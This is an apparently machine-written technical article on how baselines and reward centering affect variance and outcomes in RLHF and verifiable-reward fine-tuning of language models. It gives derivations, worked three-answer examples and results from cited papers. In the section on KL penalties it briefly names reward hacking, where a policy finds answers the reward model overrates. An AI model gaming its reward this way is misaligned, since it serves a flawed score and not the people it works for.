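# How baselines and reward centering shape stability and outcomes in preference fine-tuning

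## What does preference fine-tuning push up, and what does it push down?

Preference fine-tuning is a stage of language model training in which people, or other models, choose the better of several answers to a prompt. Training then makes answers like the preferred ones more probable and answers like the rejected ones less probable. This stage normally follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and instruction tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes what this stage teaches as largely style and "subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify".

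Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a neighboring stage of training, applies the same kind of update to tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. Much of the recent research on baselines studies this stage, and the findings may not carry over unchanged to human preferences.

Both stages need a dividing line between good and bad answers. That line is the baseline, a number that the training algorithm subtracts from each answer's reward. If an answer earns a reward of 0.5, the update makes that answer more probable when the baseline is 0 and less probable when it is 1.

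### A policy and a reward

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and draws one. The probability of a complete answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so for any prompt x the model defines a probability distribution over all possible answers y. In reinforcement learning this distribution is called the policy, written π(y | x). Lambert explains that in preference fine-tuning the whole answer usually counts as one move with one reward, whereas a policy for a game or a robot makes many moves and collects rewards along the way.

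The reward is a number that rates the answer. Often it comes from a reward model, a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers fit the reward model to predict these choices. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards mean an even chance for each answer, and a gap of 1 means that annotators should pick the higher-rated answer 73 percent of the time. Only the gap enters the formula. Adding 10 to every reward leaves every prediction as it was, so comparisons alone give a learned reward no natural zero.

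On tasks with checkable answers, a program assigns the reward instead of a reward model. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) uses a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses +1 and −1. Both schemes rank answers identically, but without a baseline they train the model differently.

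### The basic update

A training step starts when the policy draws an answer to a prompt. The reward model or checker rates the answer, and the algorithm subtracts the baseline b. What remains, r − b, is the advantage. The algorithm then changes the model's parameters θ by

Δθ = α (r − b) ∇θ log π(y | x),

where α is a positive step size. The last factor, the gradient of the answer's log-probability, goes by the name of the score. (The word has nothing to do with the number that a reward model gives.) It is the direction in parameter space that makes this particular answer more probable. The sign of the advantage therefore fixes the direction of the push. With a positive advantage the answer becomes more probable, with a negative one less probable, and with an advantage of zero the answer contributes nothing to the step.

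This is the REINFORCE algorithm, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, and it included a baseline from the start. Its name abbreviates a product of factors, one of which, "offset reinforcement", is the reward minus a baseline.

Plain REINFORCE with a baseline is enough for real preference tuning. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, trained some reward models on human comparisons and others on comparisons by a larger language model, then used them to tune a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with REINFORCE and a baseline. On a summarization task, human evaluators preferred the tuned model to its starting point 73 percent of the time with human feedback and 71 percent with AI feedback. The experiment compared sources of feedback, not baselines, so it doesn't show how much the baseline contributed.

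Developers compute the baseline in several ways. Lee and colleagues trained a separate value model, a network that predicts the reward to expect. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) reports that recent RLHF systems often avoid the overhead of such a network by sampling a group of answers to the same prompt and comparing them. The simplest baseline is then the group's mean reward. Subtracting it is one form of reward centering, which means shifting rewards so that they average to zero. Developers can also center rewards over a batch of prompts or over all the data, so the same answer can be above the baseline under one choice and below it under another.

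### How large is each push?

A reward of 1 or 0 makes the bookkeeping easy. Let p be the solve rate, the fraction of the policy's attempts at a prompt that succeed. Each success has advantage 1 − b and each failure has advantage −b. Averaged over many answers, the update is

(1 − b) p × (average score of successes) − b (1 − p) × (average score of failures).

The upward push on successes thus has size (1 − b)p, and the downward push on failures has size b(1 − p). In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) build on a decomposition by Thrampoulidis and colleagues and call these the positive and negative gradient mass. They also multiply both by a factor c, which gives some prompts more weight than others. When c = 1, the baseline b alone sets the balance between the two pushes.

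For a hard problem with a solve rate of 0.2, a baseline of 0 gives an upward push of 0.2 and no downward push, which is why Thrampoulidis and colleagues remark that plain REINFORCE on such rewards ignores wrong answers. With a baseline of 1, successes contribute nothing and the downward push is 0.8. If the baseline equals the solve rate p, both pushes equal p(1 − p), here 0.16, and the update is p(1 − p) times the difference between the average score of successes and that of failures. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls this difference the gradient gap and treats it as the true direction of improvement.

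How strongly a single answer is pushed up or down depends on how many answers in its group are correct. Suppose two of eight sampled answers are correct, so the group mean is 0.25. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. The advantages total 1.5 for the correct answers and −1.5 for the wrong ones, but each correct answer has three times the weight of a wrong one. On an easier prompt where six of the eight are correct, each wrong answer has three times the weight of a correct one. When all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt in that step.

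Changing the reward coding from 1 and 0 to +1 and −1 effectively changes the baseline. If r is the reward coded as 1 or 0, the new reward is exactly 2(r − ½). Using +1 and −1 with no baseline is therefore the same, apart from the factor of 2, as using 1 and 0 with a baseline of ½. On the hard problem above, the total force pushing failures down is then four times the total force pushing successes up (0.4 against 0.1, before doubling).

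The same calculation works when a reward model gives graded scores instead of passes and failures. The upward push is the sum of π(y | x)(r − b) over answers with a reward above the baseline b, and the downward push is the sum of π(y | x)(b − r) over answers with a reward below it. "Success" here just means a reward above the baseline, so moving the baseline moves answers from one group to the other.

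### Why does a push on one answer move the others?

The probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, so if one answer becomes more probable, the others together must become less probable. In a language model, the softmax function ensures this by turning the network's raw outputs, called logits, into positive numbers that sum to one.

Zhu and colleagues showed that an upward push on the token the model sampled raises its logit and lowers the logits of all other tokens. A downward push does the reverse, raising the other logits in proportion to each token's current probability. In their example, the model wrongly answers "6" to a word problem. The update lowers the logit of "6" and raises those of alternatives such as "7", the correct answer, with the largest increase for the alternative the model already considered most likely.

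Upward and downward pushes therefore differ in where they move probability. An upward push moves it to the answer that the policy sampled, while a downward push moves it away from that answer, and the model's existing leanings determine which other answers gain. This is useful if the next most likely answers are good, but if they are poor, the push spreads probability over other mistakes. Because the same weights produce all answers to all prompts, a push on one answer can also change the probability of similar answers, including answers to other prompts.

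### Whose answers, and how far from the start?

Training is on-policy when a model learns from answers its current version wrote, and off-policy when an older version or another model wrote them. The model that wrote the answers is called the behavior policy. The derivation of the basic update assumes on-policy answers, but Lambert notes that strict on-policy training is slow and that large systems mostly run slightly off-policy. Even with identical parameters, the generation and training software can compute slightly different probabilities.

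A standard correction weights each answer by the importance ratio, which is the answer's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the behavior policy (the older model that wrote it). If those probabilities are 0.3 and 0.6, the answer gets half weight.

Most preference tuning also has a brake. A fixed copy of the model from before this stage serves as the reference model, and the algorithm maximizes

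average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the KL divergence measures how far the policy π has moved from the reference π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is there to prevent reward hacking, in which the policy finds answers that the reward model overrates. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that some recent projects omit it, among them the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo.

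A direct preference objective, such as the well-known Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), trains the model on stored pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It widens the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities, each measured relative to the reference model, and needs neither a separate reward model nor newly generated answers.

### Three answers and three baselines

In this example, the policy can give only three answers to a prompt: A with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.3 and C with probability 0.2. The rewards are 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C, so the mean reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.65. The table shows each answer's advantage under three baselines, the direction of the push when the policy draws that answer, and the total push in each direction.

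| Baseline | A | B | C | Total upward push | Total downward push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 (up) | +0.5 (up) | 0 (none) | 0.65 | 0 |
| 0.65 | +0.35 (up) | −0.15 (down) | −0.65 (down) | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| 1 | 0 (none) | −0.5 (down) | −1 (down) | 0 | 0.35 |

The mediocre answer B shows the effect most clearly. If each answer has its own logit, the step size is 1, and the policy samples B, then a baseline of 0 raises B's probability from 0.30 to 0.43 and lowers A's from 0.50 to 0.39, even though A is the best answer. The mean reward drops to about 0.60. With a baseline of 0.65, B falls to 0.27 and A rises to 0.53. With a baseline of 1, B falls to 0.20 and A rises to 0.60. Even the worthless answer C rises from 0.20 to 0.21, because it receives some of the probability that B loses.

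Which baseline looks best depends on the draw. The baseline of 1 looks best on this one, but when the policy draws A, the best answer, that baseline gives an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing, while a baseline of 0 pushes A up with full weight. The average update over many draws is the same for all three baselines, as long as the answers come from the current policy and the baseline does not depend on which answer was drawn. The baselines then differ only in how widely single steps scatter around that average.

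Real training runs for a finite number of steps with few samples per prompt. It often uses answers from another policy, and some methods rescale the advantages or use no reward. When does the baseline affect only the noise, and when does it affect the result?

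## How does a baseline reduce noise without changing the average update?

Subtracting a baseline changes almost every individual training step but leaves the average step unchanged. This is because the score, the gradient of an answer's log-probability, averages to zero over the model's own answers. Williams (1992) proved in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* that the average REINFORCE update points along the gradient of the expected reward, whatever the baseline.

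### Why the score averages to zero

The current policy π samples an answer y to one prompt x. Weaver and Tao (2013) give a three-step proof in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

1. An average over the policy's answers weights each answer by its probability. The average score is therefore the sum of π(y | x) ∇θ log π(y | x) over all possible answers.
2. The gradient of a logarithm is ∇θ log π = ∇θπ / π. The probability in front cancels the one in the denominator, which leaves the sum of ∇θπ(y | x).
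3. A sum of gradients is the gradient of the sum. The probabilities of all answers sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, and the gradient of a constant is zero.

Write s for the score and E for the average over the policy's answers. Leaving out the step size, the average update is

E[(r − b)s] = E[rs] − bE[s] = E[rs],

so the baseline drops out. What remains, E[rs], is the gradient of the mean reward.

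We can move the baseline b outside the average only because it does not depend on which answer the policy drew. Williams requires the baseline to be independent of the sampled output, given the input and the parameters. It may depend on the prompt, on other answers to the same prompt or on rewards from earlier steps. Williams gives the example of a running average of past rewards, which meets this condition as long as it excludes the current reward. A baseline equal to the sampled answer's own reward would violate the condition and make every advantage zero, so the model would never learn.

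The proof also requires the answers to be sampled from the current policy. If another model generated them, the weight in step 1 is that model's probability, so the terms in step 2 don't cancel.

The argument still holds with a KL penalty, even though the penalty makes the effective reward, r − β log(π/π_ref), depend on the parameters being trained. This dependence adds a term, −βE[∇θ log π], to the gradient of the mean reward. The term is zero because it is the average score times a constant, as Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) point out in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*.

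The same reasoning applies to each token. Given the prompt and the tokens so far, the probabilities of the next token sum to 1, so that token's score averages to zero. The baseline can therefore differ at every token without changing the average update, as long as it depends only on the prompt and earlier tokens.

### The baseline as a control variate

To estimate an average from a few noisy samples, statisticians can subtract a control variate, a second quantity that fluctuates along with the first and whose average they already know. In policy training, the noisy quantity is rs and the control variate is bs, whose average is zero. *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning* (Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter, 2004) analyzes baselines in this way, along with actor-critic methods, which use a value model.

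How much should one subtract? The variance of the update is its average squared distance from its mean:

Var(b) = E[(r − b)²‖s‖²] − ‖E[rs]‖²,

where ‖s‖² is the squared length of the score. The second term does not contain b, so only the first matters. Expanding it gives

E[r²‖s‖²] − 2bE[r‖s‖²] + b²E[‖s‖²],

a parabola in b. Setting its derivative to zero gives the constant baseline with the least variance:

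b* = E[r‖s‖²] / E[‖s‖²].

The baseline that minimizes noise is an average of the rewards, with each answer weighted by its squared score. Answers that move the parameters a lot contribute most of the noise, so the baseline has to fit their rewards most closely.

Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2001), in an earlier paper with the same title, showed what a wrong choice costs: the variance at any baseline is the minimum plus a weighted squared distance from the optimum. For a constant baseline this reads

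Var(b) = Var(b*) + E[‖s‖²](b − b*)².

Two baselines equally far above and below b* thus produce equally noisy updates, though they can still lead to different trained models. The formula also shows that if b* is positive, any baseline above 2b* makes updates noisier than using no baseline.

### When is the mean reward the best choice?

The gap between the optimum and the mean reward is

b* − E[r] = Cov(r, ‖s‖²) / E[‖s‖²],

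where Cov is the covariance. The two coincide when rewards and squared scores are uncorrelated. With pass-or-fail rewards this means that successes and failures have the same average squared score. Decugis and colleagues argue that language models break this condition, since failed answers are often longer than correct ones and differ in entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's probabilities are.

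When there are only two possible answers, the best baseline can be far from the mean reward. Weaver and Tao recount Peter Dayan's 1990 result that the best baseline in this case weights each answer's reward by the probability of the *other* answer. Suppose the policy gives the right answer with probability 0.9 and the wrong one with probability 0.1, for rewards of 1 and 0. The mean reward is then 0.9, but the best baseline is 0.1. If each answer has its own logit, the variance at the best baseline is zero, because a success and a failure produce exactly the same update. The variance is 0.0018 with no baseline and 0.115 with the mean reward as the baseline. The mean reward is far noisier here because it combines a large advantage with a large score on the rare failure. Real prompts have many right and wrong answers, so these numbers do not carry over, but the example shows that the mean reward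 is not optimal in general.

Weaver and Tao do prove that the mean is optimal in one limit, for an endless task in which an agent keeps acting and collecting rewards. A discount factor sets how much later rewards count, and as it approaches 1, the best constant baseline approaches the long-run average reward. In their test on a system with three states, the best baseline rose from about 0.6 of the average reward at a discount factor of 0.4 to almost the full average at 0.99. This happens because most of the rewards then arrive long after any given action and hardly depend on it, so they are uncorrelated with its score. A language model's answer ends with a single reward that depends on the whole answer, so this theorem does not justify the mean reward as a baseline in preference fine-tuning.

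The mean reward is a popular baseline because it is easy to estimate and usually good enough, although Korbak and colleagues note that it is not optimal. They also applied baselines to a different kind of training, in which the model learns to match a target distribution over texts. When they steered the topic, sentiment or gender balance of generated text, adding a baseline improved the results and made training with small batches more stable.

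### The three answers again

The table below uses the earlier example. If each answer has its own logit, the score of a sampled answer is a vector with one coordinate per answer. The sampled answer's coordinate is 1 minus its probability, and every other coordinate is the negative of that answer's probability.

| Answer | Probability | Reward | Score in the coordinates (A, B, C) | Squared score |
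|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | (0.5, −0.3, −0.2) | 0.38 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | (−0.5, 0.7, −0.2) | 0.78 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | (−0.5, −0.3, 0.8) | 0.98 |

Weighted by their probabilities, the three scores sum to zero in every coordinate. For A's coordinate, the sum is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0. Weighting the scores by both probability and advantage therefore gives the same average update, (0.175, −0.045, −0.13), for every baseline. On average, training raises A and lowers B and C, even with a baseline of 0, where each draw of B pushes B up.

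The average squared score is 0.5 × 0.38 + 0.3 × 0.78 + 0.2 × 0.98 = 0.62. Multiplying each term by its reward before adding gives 0.307, so the best baseline is 0.307/0.62, or about 0.495. This is below the mean reward of 0.65 because the best answer is also the most probable and therefore has the smallest squared score.

| Baseline | Average update | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.175, −0.045, −0.13) | 0.199 |
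| 0.495 (optimum) | the same | 0.047 |
| 0.65 (mean reward) | the same | 0.062 |
| 1 | the same | 0.205 |

Averaging the updates from n independent answers divides the variance by n. Without a baseline, it would take more than four answers to match the precision of one answer with the best baseline. Using the mean reward as the baseline provides most of this gain. A baseline of 1 is slightly worse than none, as expected from the parabola.

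Adding 10 to every reward would not change a reward model's predictions about preferences. It would also leave the average update unchanged but, with a baseline of 0, raise its variance from 0.199 to about 68. Subtracting the mean reward removes the whole increase.

### Where does the baseline come from in practice?

Algorithms have to estimate the policy's mean reward on a prompt because its exact value is unknown. If the estimate is unbiased and independent of the answer it applies to, it adds E[‖s‖²] times its own variance to the variance of that answer's update. In the three-answer example, the exact mean gives a variance of 0.062. Using the reward of one other sampled answer as the baseline gives 0.156, and averaging the rewards of seven others gives 0.075.

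The oldest approach in RLHF is the value model, or critic, which predicts the final reward from the prompt and the tokens so far. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm of early RLHF, uses one. The prediction serves as the baseline, so the baseline can change from token to token. If the algorithm subtracts the prediction from the actual final reward, a bad critic adds noise but does not bias the update. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, call training a critic notoriously difficult for language models. They also show that even a perfect critic minimizes the variance only if the scores of different tokens are unrelated and if, at each point in the answer, every possible next token has a score of the same length.

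Group methods replace the critic with extra samples. The leave-one-out method draws G answers to a prompt and compares each with the mean reward of the other G − 1. That baseline is independent of the answer in question, so the proof applies exactly. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, subtracts the mean of the whole group, including the answer's own reward. This looks like a violation of Williams's condition, but the effect is harmless. If m is the mean of the other rewards, the group mean is (r + (G − 1)m)/G, and therefore

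r − group mean = ((G − 1)/G)(r − m).

Subtracting the group mean instead of the leave-one-out mean shrinks every advantage by the same factor, which acts like a slightly smaller step size. With two correct answers out of eight, leave-one-out gives each correct answer an advantage of 1 − 1/7, or about 0.857. The group mean gives 0.75, which is seven eighths of that. GRPO normally also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and this division does change the average update.

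A batch mean requires even less sampling. The algorithm draws one answer to each of many prompts and subtracts the batch's average reward from each answer's reward. REINFORCE++ is the best-known example. Since one answer hardly affects the average of hundreds, the average update stays almost the same, but the baseline fits individual prompts poorly. If the batch average is 0.5, a prompt that the model solves 95 percent of the time gets a baseline 0.45 too low. ReMax also needs little sampling. Its baseline is the reward of the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable token.

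Random noise in a baseline adds variance without changing the average update, so theory predicts that it will hurt training. Liu, Ram and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models*, a study of two models that train side by side and share reward statistics. To rule out random disturbance of the baseline as the source of any benefit from sharing, they also trained each model using GRPO with random noise added to the group baseline. They used automatically checked mathematics problems and groups of five answers. The noise slowed learning and lowered final accuracy, especially for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the general-purpose model of the two, whereas sharing real reward statistics matched or beat ordinary GRPO. But the team trained each configuration only once, and their version of GRPO also rescales advantages after subtracting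 the baseline, so the experiment doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of variance.

### Can one answer per prompt be enough?

In *BASIS*, Gong, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to match the precision of a group of answers with a single answer per prompt. Their baseline for a prompt is a weighted average of the rewards on the *other* prompts in the batch. If Vᵢ is the solve rate on prompt i and σⱼ² is the variance of the reward on prompt j, the weights that minimize the error without introducing bias are proportional to VᵢVⱼ/σⱼ². Prompts with less variable rewards get more weight, and the factor Vᵢ scales the baseline up for easy prompts and down for hard ones.

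These weights require the solve rates, which are exactly what the method is trying to find. BASIS therefore begins with rough estimates. Before training, the reference model answers each prompt several times. If it solves a fraction p of them, BASIS estimates the current solve rate as

p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p),

the value for a policy that maximizes reward under a KL penalty of strength β. A large β gives back the reference model's solve rate, and a small β describes a policy close to perfect. With p = 0.2, the estimate is 0.23 at β = 5 and 0.65 at β = 0.5. At every training step BASIS picks the β that best fits the latest rewards, so one number tracks the model's overall progress. Picking β from the same batch makes the baseline depend slightly on the answers it applies to. Gong and colleagues acknowledge this and describe a variant that uses the previous batch instead.

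They measured the baselines' accuracy against the solve rates of a partly trained mathematics model, determined from 256 answers per prompt. The mean squared error of BASIS was 69 percent lower than that of the batch mean, and also lower than that of a group mean over eight answers. Of the older methods, the batch mean was least accurate on very easy and very hard prompts, while the group mean was least accurate on prompts of medium difficulty, where rewards vary most. The group mean also had a smaller error than the leave-one-out mean, but this doesn't help training because the two produce the same update up to a constant factor.

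Gong and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with automatic checks, using three algorithms: GRPO, a simplified version called GPG, and GSPO, which computes importance ratios for whole answers instead of single tokens. Every run sampled 512 answers per step. The table gives average accuracy in percent over seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Algorithm | Group mean, 8 answers | No baseline, 1 answer | Batch mean, 1 answer | BASIS, 1 answer |
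|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.1 | 19.2 | 43.1 | 47.3 |
| GPG | 49.2 | 22.7 | 46.3 | 48.3 |
| GSPO | 50.2 | 45.8 | 49.5 | 48.1 |

BASIS trained for 150 steps and the others for 300. With GRPO, BASIS took 8.3 hours and the group method took 15.5, not counting the time to sample BASIS's reference answers beforehand. The runs without a baseline collapsed under GRPO and GPG, even though a baseline of zero gives the right average update. Part of the gap depends on when the runs were stopped, because the GPG run without a baseline peaked before the halfway point and would have scored better if stopped earlier. Under GSPO, the run without a baseline did fairly well and the simple batch mean beat BASIS, so a noisy baseline does not always ruin training.

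On a dataset of human preference comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, BASIS also reached higher training rewards late in the run than training with no baseline or with the batch mean. However, training reward is a weaker measure than human judgment of the finished model.

### Why do long answers make the noise grow?

The score of a whole answer is the sum of its tokens' scores, so its squared norm is the sum of the tokens' squared norms plus cross terms between pairs of tokens. The cross terms average to zero because the later token's score averages to zero given everything before it. The average squared norm therefore grows with every token. If tokens are equally noisy on average, it is ten times as large for an answer of 10,000 tokens as for an answer of 1,000.

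A single reward at the end multiplies this whole sum, including the scores of tokens that had nothing to do with success or failure. An error in the baseline adds E[‖s‖²](b − b*)² to the variance, so the same error adds ten times as much variance in the longer answer. A crude baseline that works for short chat replies may leave too much noise in the updates for long chains of reasoning.

In *Variance Reduction for Long-Horizon LLM-RL* (December 2025), Li, Xu and colleagues linked this noise to a common failure in which a model improves for hundreds of steps, then its gradient suddenly surges in size and its accuracy plunges. They attribute the failure to the group mean, which treats all answers as equally noisy even though their squared scores (their "energy") differ widely.

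Their remedy, the Optimal Token Baseline, is a weighted group mean that changes at every token position t:

Bₜ = (sum of reward × Wₜ) / (sum of Wₜ),

where both sums run over the group and Wₜ is the energy that an answer has accumulated up to token t. Suppose a correct answer has accumulated an energy of 10 and a wrong one 30. The baseline is then 10/40 = 0.25 instead of 0.5, so the wrong answer's tokens get an advantage of −0.25 and the correct answer's 0.75. If both have reached 40 a few hundred tokens later, the baseline is back at 0.5.

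Computing each token's true gradient would be far too expensive. The method uses the gradient with respect to the logits instead, whose squared length follows from probabilities that the model has already computed:

1 − 2 × (probability of the sampled token) + (sum of all squared token probabilities).

This formula also gives the squared scores 0.38, 0.78 and 0.98 in the three-answer example. A sampled token adds almost nothing if its probability was close to 1, and almost 2 if it was unlikely and another token had a probability close to 1.

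The baseline is optimal only under approximations. The exact solution contains cross terms between tokens, which Li and colleagues replace by assuming that the gradients of an answer's tokens tend to point the same way. This assumption cannot hold on average over the model's own answers, because the cross terms then average to zero. They also assume that answers to the same prompt have similar remaining energy.

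Each answer's own reward enters its baseline, as in the ordinary group mean, but here the resulting shrinkage varies by answer. An answer that holds a share w of the group's energy has its advantage multiplied by 1 − w, so noisy answers contribute less to the update. This changes the average update, most of all in small groups. Some of the stability may therefore come from damping noisy answers rather than from a better baseline.

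Li and colleagues trained Qwen models on mathematics problems with automatic checks, using groups of 16 answers of up to 8,192 tokens each. One model reasoned in plain text, and the other could also run Python code over several turns. The table shows each method's best accuracy, in percent, on two years of the AIME, a mathematics competition for high school students.

| Baseline | AIME 2025, text | AIME 2024, text | AIME 2025, code | AIME 2024, code |
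|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group mean (GRPO) | 25.3 | 31.4 | 18.5 | 27.6 |
| Leave-one-out mean | 24.4 | 29.0 | 20.1 | 25.0 |
| Mean weighted by length | 27.3 | 35.3 | 20.8 | 29.9 |
| Mean weighted by energy, whole answer | 30.1 | 33.1 | 21.2 | 30.6 |
| Optimal Token Baseline | 30.3 | 37.3 | 28.1 | 41.5 |

The first two baselines give the same direction of update, so the gap of up to 2.6 points between their scores roughly indicates how much chance and other settings matter. Compared with that gap, the token-level method's lead is clear with code and smaller in plain text. The table reports each run's best score, so it doesn't show how badly the unstable runs ended.

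Length was a poor proxy for noise. Variance grows with length when all tokens are equally noisy, but the longer answers within a group often had less energy, and runs that used length as the weight collapsed early. Weighting whole answers by energy delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

The new baseline also performed about as well with groups of 4 samples as with groups of 32, which cut generated tokens by 66 percent in plain text and 68 percent with code.

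An alternative explanation for such collapses is a mismatch between the generation and training software, which keeps training from being fully on-policy. Li and colleagues compared their method, the Optimal Token Baseline, with two standard corrections that cap or discard extreme importance ratios. The corrections helped in plain text but were less effective on code, while the Optimal Token Baseline stayed stable in both. It also kept the probabilities from the two programs closer together, which suggests that noisy updates can widen the mismatch.

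## Where should the zero point of a learned reward lie?

A reward model trained on comparisons has no natural zero, because comparisons determine only the differences between rewards for answers to the same prompt. The overall reward level can vary from prompt to prompt. If the baseline doesn't adjust for this, training can reinforce every answer to one prompt and penalize every answer to another.

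### What do comparisons leave open?

Adding 10 to every reward changes no prediction of the Bradley–Terry model, and the added constant may even differ from prompt to prompt. Call it C(x), where x is the prompt:

(r(x, y₁) + C(x)) − (r(x, y₂) + C(x)) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

Adding a constant to the reward changes neither the model's predictions nor the training loss, because the constant cancels when two rewards are compared. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, therefore call the model underdetermined, because for any reward model there is a family of others that fit the comparisons equally well. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that with enough comparisons the estimate converges to the true reward, but only up to an additive constant.

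Suppose a reward model assigns rewards of 5 and 6 to two answers to one prompt, and −2 and −1 to two answers to another. For both prompts, it predicts that annotators will pick the higher-reward answer 73 percent of the time. Subtracting 7 from both rewards on the first prompt would make them match the rewards on the second without changing either prediction. Annotators' comparisons therefore give no reason to think that the first prompt got better answers.

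Ratings, unlike comparisons, fix the level of the reward. If annotators grade each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4 and developers train the reward model to reproduce the grades, shifting its scores away from the grades raises the loss, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise*. They also found that on HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated answers, differences between prompts made up 34 to 64 percent of the variance in the scores of six open reward models, but almost none of the variance in the human ratings. Three of the six models had learned from ratings, so training on comparisons can't be the only reason levels drift between prompts.

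The level of a prompt's scores does carry some information about human ratings, though. On HelpSteer, an older dataset where the human ratings do differ between prompts, a prompt's mean score correlated with its mean rating at 0.40 to 0.58. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used each reward model to select the best 30 percent of answers from a pool covering 378 prompts. With raw scores, the selected answers had a mean rating of 3.20 to 3.33, against 2.83 for a random selection. Subtracting each prompt's mean score, which they estimated from separately generated answers, lowered the selected answers' mean rating by 0.07 to 0.33 points, depending on the reward model.

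Centering rewards separately for each prompt discards useful information when developers choose training data across prompts. In policy training, however, the answers to a prompt compete for probability only with each other, so adding the same constant to all their rewards gives no reason to prefer one of them.

### Three practices called reward centering

**Subtracting the long-run average reward.** *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) studies continuing tasks, in which an agent acts forever and estimates the value of each state as a discounted sum of future rewards. Every state's value contains the same offset, r̄/(1 − γ), where r̄ is the average reward per step and γ is the discount factor. In the paper's three-state example, the average reward is 1, so at a discount factor of 0.99 the offset is 100 and the three values are about 99, 100 and 101. Subtracting the average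 reward from every reward changes these values to about −1, 0 and 1, so the learner can estimate the differences between states without also having to learn the offset.

The gain from centering can be large. On a task of admitting jobs to a queue, standard Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, got worse as the discount factor approached 1, but Q-learning with centering did not. A follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025), found average improvements of 9 to 158 percent in simulated robot control.

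Reward centering does not carry over to tasks that end, such as generating an answer with a language model. Naik and colleagues give the example of an agent that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. The shortest route is best, but after centering, every reward is zero and all routes have the same total reward. Similarly, subtracting a constant c at every token would lower the total reward of a 200-token answer by 200c and that of a 100-token answer by only 100c, so it would favor short answers whenever c is positive. Subtracting c once per answer avoids this, because all answers lose the same amount.

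**Penalizing off-center rewards while the reward model trains.** Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to combine several reward models by taking, for example, the median of their scores. The median means little if each model has its own arbitrary level. They therefore added a small penalty on

(r_chosen + r_rejected)²,

where the two terms are the rewards of the preferred and the rejected answer. A pair with rewards of 5 and 6 has a sum of 11 and a squared sum of 121. Moving the rewards to −0.5 and 0.5 brings the penalty to zero and keeps the gap.

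*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) used this penalty with a coefficient of 0.001. That adds 0.121 to the loss for the pair with rewards of 5 and 6, whose gap of 1 gives an ordinary comparison loss of 0.31. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* has an example with a coefficient of 0.01, but this widely used training library leaves the penalty off by default. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) describes a centering term with the same purpose as Eisenstein's, which is to ensure that disagreement within a group of reward models reflects real uncertainty and not different offsets.

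The penalty applies to each pair separately, so it pulls the midpoint of every annotated pair toward zero, not just the dataset average. This can conflict with fitting the comparisons. If annotators compare three answers to a prompt in all possible pairs, the rewards in every pair can sum to zero only if all three rewards are zero, which would erase the gaps between them. A small penalty coefficient limits this effect.

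Training still needs a baseline even when the reward model is perfectly centered. The model's zero point is midway between the rewards of the answers that annotators saw. As the policy improves, most of its answers may earn positive rewards, and training with a baseline of 0 would raise the probability of nearly all of them.

**Subtracting a mean while the policy trains** is the baseline described in the previous sections. The mean changes as the policy changes, but the reward model stays the same. For example, *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025), which extends training on checkable answers to more subjects, subtracts the batch mean and then divides by the batch's standard deviation.

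### All data, a batch or one prompt?

The mean of the four rewards in the example is (5 + 6 − 2 − 1)/4 = 2. The table compares this global mean with a separate mean for each prompt.

| Prompt | Reward | Advantage with the global mean | Advantage with the prompt's own mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | +3 | −0.5 |
| First | 6 | +4 | +0.5 |
| Second | −2 | −4 | −0.5 |
| Second | −1 | −3 | +0.5 |

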